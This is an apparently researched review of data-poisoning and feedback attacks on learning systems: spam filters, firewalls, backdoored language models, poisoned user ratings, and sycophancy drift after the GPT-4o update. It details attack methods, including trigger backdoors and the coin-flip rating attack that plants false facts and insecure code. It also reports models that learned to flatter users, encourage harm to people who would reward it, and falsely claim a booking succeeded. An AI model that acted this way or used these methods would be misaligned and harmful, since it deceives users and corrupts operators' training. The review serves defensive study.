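The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because each attack message was very long. An attack of 204 messages made up 2% of the messages in the training set but about 86% of the words, 6.4 times as many as in all the original mail. An operator could have made the attack much harder by limiting the length or weight of each message.

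A more selective attack needs less text. A company that wants to stop a rival's bid from reaching a customer can send the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to include. In tests on 20 target emails, with 300 attack messages per target, guessing 30% of the target's words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that trains small filters with and without each new message and discards any message that makes the results much worse. It caught every message stuffed with dictionary words and discarded no ordinary spam. It could not detect the messages used in the selective attack, because they do no measurable harm until the target email arrives.

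### Firewall rules learned from live traffic

*WAPP* (2026) reports a much lower threshold for a web application firewall that learns what to allow. These firewalls check requests before they reach a website. Most look for known attacks, but some also learn what normal input looks like in each form field and block everything else. If they learn from live traffic, they also learn to treat any attack that the existing rules miss as normal.

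The main test used the username field of a deliberately insecure practice website. The firewall learned from 990 harmless requests plus a varying number of hostile ones, and the researchers then sent it ten attacks.

| Hostile share of training requests | Hostile requests, approximately | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | none |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% on average |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% on average |
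| 1% or more | 10 or more | all |

The paper calls the firewall "Degraded" at 0.2% and "Broken" at 0.5%. Kloft and Laskov's detector withstood 5% or more because honest requests kept pulling its average back. Honest requests don't correct a list of permitted characters in this way, because a username without a quotation mark doesn't cancel a hostile one that contains it. A few hostile examples can therefore add the character to the list, unless the system requires a minimum frequency.

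Watching for false alarms would not have caught this attack, because the poisoned firewall had become more permissive and still accepted every legitimate username in the test. Even without poisoning, the firewall let through 30% of the attacks in a comment field, because legitimate comments contain much of the same punctuation.

The researchers then added trust filtering, which uses seven signals to decide what the firewall may learn from. These include whether the existing rules flagged a request, whether the website answered it successfully, and whether similar requests came from at least 50 internet addresses over at least 12 hours. The most useful signal was a minimum frequency, under which the firewall admits a special character only if it appears in at least 90% of the values in that field.

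On a separate dataset in which about 10% of the training requests were hostile, trust filtering cut the share of attacks let through from 35% to 9%. The share of rules that admitted at least one attack fell from 73% to 11%. The paper combines these two measures into a resilience score, which rose from 53% to 90%. Without the minimum frequency, the score was 77%. More than a third of the hostile requests passed the filter, but most no longer affected the rules.

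On the username field, the default version of the defence blocked all ten attacks even when 10% of the traffic was hostile, but it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. Lowering the minimum frequency to 10% fixed this in a later test with 43 legitimate usernames, and the firewall still blocked all 13 real attacks.

Without a minimum frequency, a handful of requests may be enough for an attacker, however much honest traffic there is. A minimum forces the attacker to supply a definite share of the traffic, which the operator sets. But the lower setting that lets real usernames through also makes poisoning easier. In another of the paper's tests, attackers spread their requests over 60 addresses and got a forbidden character into as many as half of the values, which was too few for the 90% rule but would have passed a 10% one.

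These results all come from small test websites with simulated visitors, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other systems, but the difference between learning an average and learning a list of exceptions should still apply.

### When the number of examples matters more than their share

In a running average, every honest report helps offset the hostile ones. A large language model can learn to behave differently in different situations, so honest examples about cooking do little to correct a falsehood about a small company. Hostile users' influence on a subject therefore depends on their share of the examples about that subject, rather than their share of all examples.

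*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) analyses what an attacker can achieve by concentrating on one subject, for systems that sort things into two classes. Suppose the training data covers d subjects equally and an attacker controls a share η of it. If all of the attacker's data is on one subject, it makes up about dη of the examples on that subject. With 100 subjects, an attacker who controls 0.1% of all the data can control about 10% of the data on one subject.

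They prove that, in the worst case, the attacker can raise the error rate on the targeted question by about √(dη), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In the example, this is roughly 30 percentage points. The square root comes from questions where the honest evidence is almost evenly balanced. The learner has to switch answers somewhere near the balance point, and a small amount of poison there has an unusually large effect. Because the attacker in this model sees all the training data and the question in advance, the result is a limit on what any learner can guarantee, not a forecast.

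In the extreme case, the honest data contains nothing on the subject. An attacker can create such a subject by inventing a trigger, a phrase that honest people never write, and supplying examples that pair it with the response they want. This is called a backdoor. Every example containing the trigger is hostile, so v is 100% for that subject no matter how much other data the model learns from. The attack's success then depends on whether there are enough examples for the model to learn the pattern.

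*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment at the time on poisoning a language model's pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and uses enormous amounts of text, mostly from the public web. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger. Each began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments.

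The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no extra protection. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so a percentage threshold that looks very strict could let the attack through.

Clean text may have no bearing on the trigger, or it may weaken the attack while larger models, which learn more from each example, make up for the loss. The team trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack was about equally effective. This favours the first explanation, because only the amount of clean text differed between models of the same size.

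The finding has limits for systems that learn from their users. The attackers in the experiment wrote whole documents, whereas a chatbot user who only rates answers has less control over the text. The backdoor affects only people who use the trigger, and gibberish is easy to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

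The paper's smaller experiments are closer to the update loop of a public chatbot because they tested fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a more specific set of examples. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The result held for an open model from Meta and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

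Two studies from 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed to change a model's behavior is not quite constant. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer in German when addressing someone called Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. The minimum seems to depend on the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each change to its weights), which was 128 in this case. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the effect remained strong even among 400,000 clean examples. The paper also found that adding clean data can make the poison more effective. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on its size and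 on how far its training has progressed.

Attacks without a trigger have to compete with honest text, and their effect seems to grow with the amount of poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted comments in public discussions to favour one of two rival names, then measured how often a model preferred that name. In a small model with 65 million weights, the preference rose from 55% to 58% when the comments made up 0.001% of the training text, to 65% at 0.01% and to 74% at 0.1%. The number of comments rose along with their share, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. But the change was gradual, unlike the sharp threshold for a backdoor.

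Later training also removed much of the effect. After the researchers trained the same model to follow instructions, the 19-point rise at the highest dose shrank to 7 points. In larger models, those with 709 million weights or more, under 15% of the original effect remained.

An operator that wants to limit poisoning should therefore cap the number of suspicious examples about any one subject or phrase, as well as their overall share. In a training set of a million examples, like Meta's, a cap of 0.1% hostile data would allow 1,000 poisoned examples, four times the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed.

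## Manipulation through votes, clicks and ratings

Most users of a public system can choose which of its outputs to reward, and they can often get it to produce the output they want. They have less control than attackers who send spam or plant documents, because those attackers write the text that the system learns from. A shopper can click on products but cannot edit the shop's recommendations, and a person who rates a chatbot's answers does not write them.

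Even sincere votes can have this effect. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes an attack on LMArena, a website that ranks AI models by asking people which of two answers to their prompt is better. Someone who wants to promote a model finds the language in which it does best against its rivals, then submits prompts only in that language. The researchers simulated this by adding up to 10,000 comparisons, about 10% of the votes in the dataset. Later tests of new models that reuse these prompts will also favour models similar to the promoted one.

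### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Shops, video sites and social networks often use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from other people's behaviour. The system records ratings, clicks or purchases in a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. It then suggests items that similar users chose, or items that people often choose together.

An attacker can manipulate a site's recommendations by opening fake accounts. In a shilling attack, which researchers have studied since at least 2004, each fake account rates items as the intended customers would and gives the promoted item a top rating. In a co-visitation attack, fake users visit two items together so that the site recommends one to people who view the other. Researchers had used this attack on YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp by 2017, according to *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues,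 2025).

These attacks usually need many accounts. Mao and colleagues report that attacks in earlier work needed at least 1% of users, or 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. They aimed for an attack that needed only 0.05%, or 500 accounts.

Their method promotes the item indirectly. It is hard to get an obscure book recommended to people who have shown no interest in that kind of book, so the attacker picks a second item, called the trigger item, that is easier to promote to them. The fake profiles contain both items, so the recommender learns to associate them. When the trigger item moves up in the recommendations, the obscure book does too.

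To choose the trigger item, the attacker trains a substitute recommender on public data from the same platform, briefly tries to promote each candidate and keeps the one with the best result. The attacker then fills the fake profiles with random purchases plus the two items, and repeatedly adjusts the purchases to find which changes help most in the substitute. The experiments trained the substitute on half of the users in each dataset, then tested the attack on recommenders trained on all of them.

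Mao and colleagues measured how often the promoted item appeared among a target user's top 20 recommendations. These results are for one of the three recommenders they attacked, with fake accounts equal in number to 0.1% of the users in the attacker's half of the data.

| Dataset | Fake accounts | No attack | Earlier attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
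| Amazon art supplies | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| Steam games | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens films | 3 | 5.36% | 5.57% | 6.51% |

Ten fake accounts are very few, but their effect was also small. The percentages for books are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests a target group of about 1,050 people. Of these, 12 would have seen the promoted book with ten fake accounts, and four with five. The result for films is less certain. With a single fake account, the rate rose from 5.8% to 6.2%, less than the difference between two runs without any attack.

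The target users in these tests had similar tastes. When the researchers aimed at a random third of all users instead, ten fake accounts got the book to only 0.40% of them.

The evidence on detection is mixed. The researchers tested an existing detector of fake profiles, scoring it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.22 at most, so it usually ranked fake profiles as less suspicious than real ones. Reversing its ranking would make it fairly useful. A simple check for unusual pairs of items scored 0.72. Putting the pair in only 30% of the fake profiles reduced this score to 0.61, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 0.74% to 0.40%.

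Mao and colleagues did not test the attack against registration limits, bot detection or the other defences of a live platform. Their study shows that the number of accounts required can be much lower than 1% of users, but it does not show that anyone could carry out the attack on Amazon today.

Some attacks on recommenders need no fake likes. In *The Like Trap* (2026), the attacker publishes posts in five stages, and the users' own likes lead the recommender from one stage to the next. Posts from the first two stages collected likes during the first 100 rounds, while posts from the last stage appeared mainly after that. The users in this experiment were AI agents, so it is unclear how readily people would behave the same way.

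### Early attacks on human feedback

Chatbots that learn from ratings have a similar weakness. *LLM in the Middle*, a 2025 review of security threats to language-model applications, includes "feedback poisoning" through the rating option. The first experiments, however, looked at the people companies pay to compare answers, and at public datasets of such comparisons.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a malicious annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to each, and marks the more harmful of the model's two answers as the better one. The annotator aims to create a backdoor, so that the model gives harmful answers to anyone who adds the word to a prompt.

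Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Getting the behaviour into the chatbot itself took about 5%, although a smaller share was enough if training lasted longer or the attacker kept to one topic. Rando and Tramèr attribute the chatbot's robustness partly to the two stages of training and partly to the attacker's inability to write the model's answers.

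In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned two datasets by adding comparisons in which the preferred answer praised or criticised a chosen subject, such as Coca-Cola or refugees. The added comparisons made up 1% of the dataset built from Reddit votes and 4.6% of the other.

The poisoned reward models scored the planted answers higher than the answers people had originally preferred in about 90% of cases. Clean reward models already did so 65% of the time on the Reddit data but only 22% on the other dataset, so poisoning caused a much larger rise on the second. In most experiments, one round of training on the reward model's choices was enough to double the frequency of the statements the attacker wanted, and further rounds increased it. Using different data for the reward model and the chatbot weakened the attack.

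### How a rating changes the model

An ordinary user has less power than either of these attackers, because the user can't add finished answers and usually rates one answer at a time. Some training methods can use single ratings directly, and a common one is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). In the experiments in *KTO* (2024), learning from good-or-bad ratings worked at least as well as learning from pairs of answers.

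Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. In the version of KTO that Hilel and colleagues used to study poisoned ratings, the loss for one rated answer is

loss = 1 − σ( f β [ r(x, y) − z ] )

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. As before, r(x, y) is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the old one to give answer y to prompt x. The term z is the average of r over the new model's answers, so it measures how far the model has moved overall. The constant β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the model. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

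Before training, r and z are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. If an answer with a thumbs-up becomes twice as likely while z stays close to 0, r rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.483. For an answer with a thumbs-down, the same change would raise the loss to 0.517. The fuller formula in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) also lets an operator weight the two kinds of rating differently.

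Direct preference optimization (DPO), another common method, needs pairs of answers to the same prompt. If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ] )

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall because the rejected answer has become less likely, even if the preferred one hasn't become more likely. Reward models usually learn from a loss of the same form, with their scores for the two answers in place of βr.

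Under KTO, an attacker gains the most from a prompt that makes the model give the planted answer about half the time. Suppose the model has only two possible answers to a prompt, the planted one with probability p and a harmless one with probability 1 − p. We can write p = σ(s), where training can raise or lower s. At the start of training, a thumbs-up on the planted answer raises s in proportion to 1 − p, because the derivative of log p with respect to s is 1 − p.

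If p, the probability of the harmful answer, is 99%, a thumbs-up has almost no effect. If p is 1%, each thumbs-up has a strong effect, but the attacker can give one only about once in a hundred attempts. The average push per attempt is p(1 − p), or 2p(1 − p) if the attacker also gives the harmless answer a thumbs-down whenever it appears.

| Probability of the planted answer | Average push per attempt |
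|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 68% | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.02 |

This calculation simplifies what happens in training, because real answers contain many words, each with its own probability. But it does show why anything between about 30% and 70% is nearly as good for the attacker as exactly 50%.

### The coin-flip attack

An attacker can give a false claim a thumbs-up only if the model makes it, and chatbots rarely say on their own that an invented animal exists. To get such a claim, Hilel and colleagues asked the model to flip a coin and reply with either a false sentence or a harmless one. The attacker then gives the false sentence a thumbs-up and the harmless one a thumbs-down. The group's 2026 poster reports that this prompt produced the false sentence 68% of the time with Zephyr-7B, a small open model, 47% with Qwen 2.5 and 43% with GPT-5.

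The attack can harm other users only if what the model learns carries over to normal conversations, in which nobody mentions a coin. To encourage this, a second version of the attack ends the prompt with an ordinary question, such as what the animal is. Training then rewards the false sentence when it follows the question other people will ask.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned. They invented two animals, the wag and the drizzle, and tested the model with multiple-choice questions about them. The model chose the planted facts in 5% of questions before training, and afterwards in 51% with the plain coin-flip prompt and 65% with the question added. When the attacker could write the answers directly, the figure was 97%, so restricting the attacker to the model's own outputs weakened the attack but didn't prevent it.

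The model's score on a short general-knowledge exam stayed at about 60%. An operator who looked only at scores like this would not have noticed the attack.

Planting false financial news, such as a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 share index or a cancelled iPhone, worked better. In multiple-choice tests of the version with the question added, the poisoned model chose the false stories over true statements 86.7% of the time, according to Hilel and colleagues' poster. The starting point was also higher, as the model chose the false headlines about 30% of the time without poisoning.

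The researchers also varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary data, and did 240 training runs for each combination. Between 250 and 1,000 poisoned ratings were usually enough for a success rate of 75% to 87%. At a minute each, one person could produce 250 ratings in about four hours. This fits the finding for planted documents that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share of the data.

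It is less clear how well the attack works when poisoned ratings are mixed with many ordinary ones. The revised paper reports a 73% success rate with one poisoned rating for every hundred ordinary ones. The first version reported the same rate with 1,000 poisoned ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, or one for every ten. With the same 1,000 poisoned ratings and only 2,000 ordinary ones, the rate was 85%, so ordinary data did offer some protection.

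The third target was computer code. The attacker rewarded code that connects to a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the site's security certificate, which would let a criminal intercept the traffic. In the first version of the paper, this attack took far more poisoned ratings, 2,000 out of 5,000. The poisoned model preferred the insecure code in 53% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 3% or less before.

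### From multiple choice to ordinary answers

These percentages don't measure how often a user would see the planted answer. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers compared the probabilities of two given sentences and counted a success if the planted one was more likely. If training raises the probability of the planted sentence from one in a billion to one in a million, while the harmless one stays at one in ten million, the test counts as a success, but someone who asks an open question will almost never see the planted sentence. A model that favored neither sentence would score about 50%, so a rise from 5% to 51% is large but doesn't show that the model has firmly learned that wags exist.

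The revised paper therefore also included open questions, with GPT-4o judging the answers. Invented facts and false news mostly did not appear at ordinary volumes of training data. Even at large volumes, success rates were only 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news, according to Hilel and colleagues' poster.

Insecure code appeared in 60% of cases, probably because the flaw is a single setting in an otherwise normal program. The model already knew how to write both the secure and insecure versions, so the attack only had to make the insecure one more likely. With an invented animal, by contrast, the model has to produce a whole claim that it has no other reason to make.

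For the open-ended tests, Hilel and colleagues also trained the model with a lower learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, to keep it from collapsing under KTO. The gap between the multiple-choice and open-ended results may therefore not be due only to the type of question.

The attack was much weaker under DPO, with a success rate of at most 11%. The drop is large enough that the choice of training method matters a good deal to an operator. Hilel and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their revised paper that the vulnerability is "not loss-specific", which may be right in principle.

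Other work suggests a reason for the drop. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to make models express a negative view of AI. The attack succeeded 30% of the time with the model Pythia and 7% with Qwen. The paper also compared the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and concluded that the learned preference carried over only partly to the answers the models wrote. One would expect this from a loss that depends only on the difference between two answers.

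DPO is not safe in general, though. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success rates against models that handle both images and text, with only 2% of the pairs poisoned. The attacker in that study had far more control than a chatbot user has, building a pool of pairs and selecting the most effective ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who can only reverse the labels on existing pairs. The paper notes that these reversals affect the trained model less directly and less predictably than attacks that alter rewards freely.

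Nobody has shown that the coin-flip attack works on a commercial chatbot. Hilel and colleagues simulated all of the feedback and ran the training experiments on one small model, Zephyr, with two animals, four headlines and one coding flaw. Zephyr's developers had already trained it on the dataset that supplied the ordinary ratings, so those ratings contained little new information for the model and may have counteracted the poisoned feedback less than fresh ratings would. The researchers contacted the major providers but could not test any filters those companies use. A simple filter could remove hundreds of nearly identical requests to flip a coin, though an attacker could vary the wording.

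A reward model like Meta's would probably make the attack harder still. Even if poisoned ratings trained it to score claims about wags highly, it could reward such a claim only if the chatbot had made one. Rando and Tramèr ran into the same problem when they tried to pass their trigger from the reward model to the chatbot. It would be less of a problem for an attack that promotes insecure code, because chatbots sometimes write insecure code even without an attack.

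User ratings can change a commercial model. OpenAI found in 2025 that user feedback had helped make GPT-4o too flattering, a broad change in tone across many conversations. But the evidence that one person can plant a specific error is so far limited to a laboratory result, which is strong for insecure code and weak for invented facts.

### Limiting what a few votes can do

An operator can also choose a training method in which a few votes rarely affect the result. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called BBoxER, which does not train on individual ratings. It repeatedly makes a random change to a small part of the model, compares the changed version with the best one so far and keeps the winner. If users decide each comparison by majority vote, the only information the model gets from them in each round is which version won.

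Labiad and colleagues give a limit on what an attacker can achieve:

P(different final model) ≤ b (2m + 1) / √(2πs)

Here b is the number of rounds, s is the number of votes per round, and m is the number of votes per round that the attacker can change. The left side is the probability that these changes produce a different final model than honest voting would have.

In a single round, an attacker who changes m votes can overturn the result only if the honest count was within m votes of a tie, and there are 2m + 1 such counts. If the two versions are equally popular, which is the best case for the attacker, each of these counts has a probability of at most 1/√(2πs), according to the paper. Multiplying by b allows for an overturned result in any of the rounds.

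Suppose a company holds 20 rounds of a million votes each. The square root is then about 2,507, so someone who changes one vote per round has at most a 20 × 3 / 2,507 = 2.4% chance of affecting the final model.

The published limit, 1/√(2πs), seems to be too low by a factor of two. With two voters and two equally popular versions, the chance of a tie is 50%, but the limit is 28%. With many voters, the chance of a tie is close to 2/√(2πs). Doubling the limit corrects this and raises the chance in the example to 4.8%.

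The formula counts votes rather than people, so fake accounts quickly weaken the guarantee. The table shows this for the same example, assuming each fake account changes one vote per round.

| Fake accounts | Published limit | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 17% | 34% |
| 31 | 50% | no guarantee |
| 63 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The corrected formula no longer rules anything out when 31 of a million voters (0.003%) are fake accounts. Labiad and colleagues point out that an attack gets harder as the number of voters grows, because the attacker needs roughly √s / b votes per round. But with a hundred times as many voters, the attacker needs only ten times as many fake accounts, which is a smaller share of the total. The proof also assumes that people vote independently, which would not hold if a campaign persuaded many real users to vote the same way.

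An attacker who gets past this limit may still fail, because the formula assumes a nearly tied vote in every round. If 51% of people really prefer one version, it will win by about 20,000 votes out of a million, and the attacker would have to change about 10,000 votes. Even in a close round, the attacker can only choose between two versions that the method has generated. To plant the wag, the attacker would have to wait for a random change that happened to make the model believe in it. This protects the model much better than KTO does, where the attacker's chosen sentence goes straight into the training data.

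BBoxER's protection against poisoning comes with slow learning. With two possible results per round, b rounds can lead to at most 2^b different final models, however many people vote. In tests on school maths problems, 300 rounds raised one 8-billion-weight model's score from 77.3% to 78.6%, and a smaller model's from 80.0% to 83.6%. In another comparison, ordinary fine-tuning improved the score about twice as much as 1,200 rounds of BBoxER did. These tests used automatically checked answers instead of votes. The claim of protection against poisoning rests on the proof, not on a simulated attack.

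Collecting enough votes would also be difficult. If users rated 0.1% of messages, the rate at which people gave hearts to Meta's chatbot, a million votes would require a billion messages, and each round would require another billion. Labiad and colleagues suggest adding BBoxER to ordinary training. In that case, the guarantee covers only the final adjustments, and anything the model learned earlier from poisoned ratings remains.

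## Drift caused by ordinary user approval

A system that learns from its users can go wrong even if every user is sincere. Operators would like to reward answers that leave people better off, but they can't easily measure that, so they reward answers that people approve of. These are usually the same answers, since one that solves a problem tends to get a thumbs-up. When they differ, training favours the approved answer.

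The best-known result is sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or excessive agreement. Sycophancy is a form of reward gaming, also called reward hacking, in which training raises a system's reward without producing what the operator wanted.

### Why honest ratings can mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why an honest user might reward a bad answer. People like to hear that they are right. They rate an answer within moments, while bad advice may take months to cause harm. They also can't see everything the system does. If a chatbot falsely reports that it has booked a flight, the traveller may thank it and only discover at the airport that there is no booking.

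Ratings of a real chatbot show the same problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could give people false beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some conversations Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic partners, and a few people who sent them later regretted it because the words weren't really theirs.

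The team also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this sort received a thumbs-up more often than average. The team measured the potential for harm, which is easier to see in a transcript than harm itself, and users who rate conversations may not be typical. Some users may also want someone else to decide for them. But a company that trained on these ratings would reward the riskier answers. A reward model would not reliably prevent this, because even one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier of two answers higher.

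### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

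OpenAI had already updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness five times since launching it in May 2024. For each update, staff test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one model. In the last stage of training, the reward combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

The April update combined changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

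A small example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose training has to choose between an honest answer and a flattering one. The primary signal scores them 0.8 and 0.6, while the approval signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which simplifies to w > 1/3. If one change raises w from 0 to 0.2, the honest answer still wins, and a test of that change finds nothing wrong. The same is true of a second change of the same size. With both changes, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer wins. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so the example illustrates the mechanism only.

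### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a live trial liked it. The safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

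Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model to get a feel for it, which the company calls a "vibe check". Some of those who tried this update said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it despite their concerns, because the numbers were favourable and the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives some background, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and sent the few with the best intelligence and safety scores to live trials. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it each day.

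The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the company had a clearer warning than its own account suggests. It could also have tested for the problem, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

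OpenAI used user approval twice, first as part of the reward in training and then as a reason to launch the model. A live trial that measures how much people like a model cannot show that training has made it too likeable. The trial will rank the most flattering version first, and the more versions the company tries, the more flattering the winner is likely to be.

### The rollback and OpenAI's promises

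The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it removed much of the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

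OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also promised more ways for users to test models before release and a choice of several default personalities. The fuller account of 2 May added changes to the release process:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the live trial looks good.
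- Staff will test for sycophancy before each release, and their own impressions of a model will count for more.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who have agreed to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The first of these promises most directly addresses what went wrong, because it lets a tester's judgement outweigh an approval score. But it depends on managers being willing to act on that judgement when the numbers look good enough to launch.

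Restoring the earlier version solved only part of the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too flattering. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. User approval can therefore push a product towards sycophancy through its managers' targets, even after engineers have corrected the training.

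### How much of the flattery came from ratings

Two papers from late 2026 question whether learning from people's preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose developers had published the whole training process. It concludes that the trait arises mostly before preference tuning, during pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The paper objects that the usual explanation blames users, when developers decide how to train the model and tend to gain from the extra use that sycophancy brings.

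*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. One study found sycophancy in models straight after pretraining, but a later check did not find it in OpenAI's pretrained models. The paper also cites a 2025 benchmark, ELEPHANT, in which models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. The ELEPHANT study found that human preference datasets reward this type of agreement.

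These findings are compatible with OpenAI's explanation. A model can pick up flattery from its pretraining text, and ratings can then make it more frequent. The March version was sycophantic before the April reward, which fits this account. Standard preference data also differs from millions of live ratings, because it consists of fixed pairs of answers that annotators have compared. But the new evidence weakens the idea that an operator could cure sycophancy just by ignoring thumbs-up ratings.

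### Simulated users who reward harm

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams and colleagues tested how far this kind of drift could go. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training, on feedback from simulated users, which were themselves language models. The simulated user rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on these with KTO, the method that learns from single ratings. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

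They built four settings and about 130,000 opening situations. At first, every simulated user was one who could be led to reward harmful answers. The model learned to do so within a few rounds:

- In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged people who wanted to steal, drink or use violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- When people were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks.
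- On political questions, it agreed strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

The researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users sensible, so that only 2% would reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage those 2% and to treat everyone else properly. It could recognise the 2% from notes about their character, such as a remark that someone was gullible. In another test, with a different mix of users, the only clue was a favourite colour, and the model still learned to encourage people who liked red.

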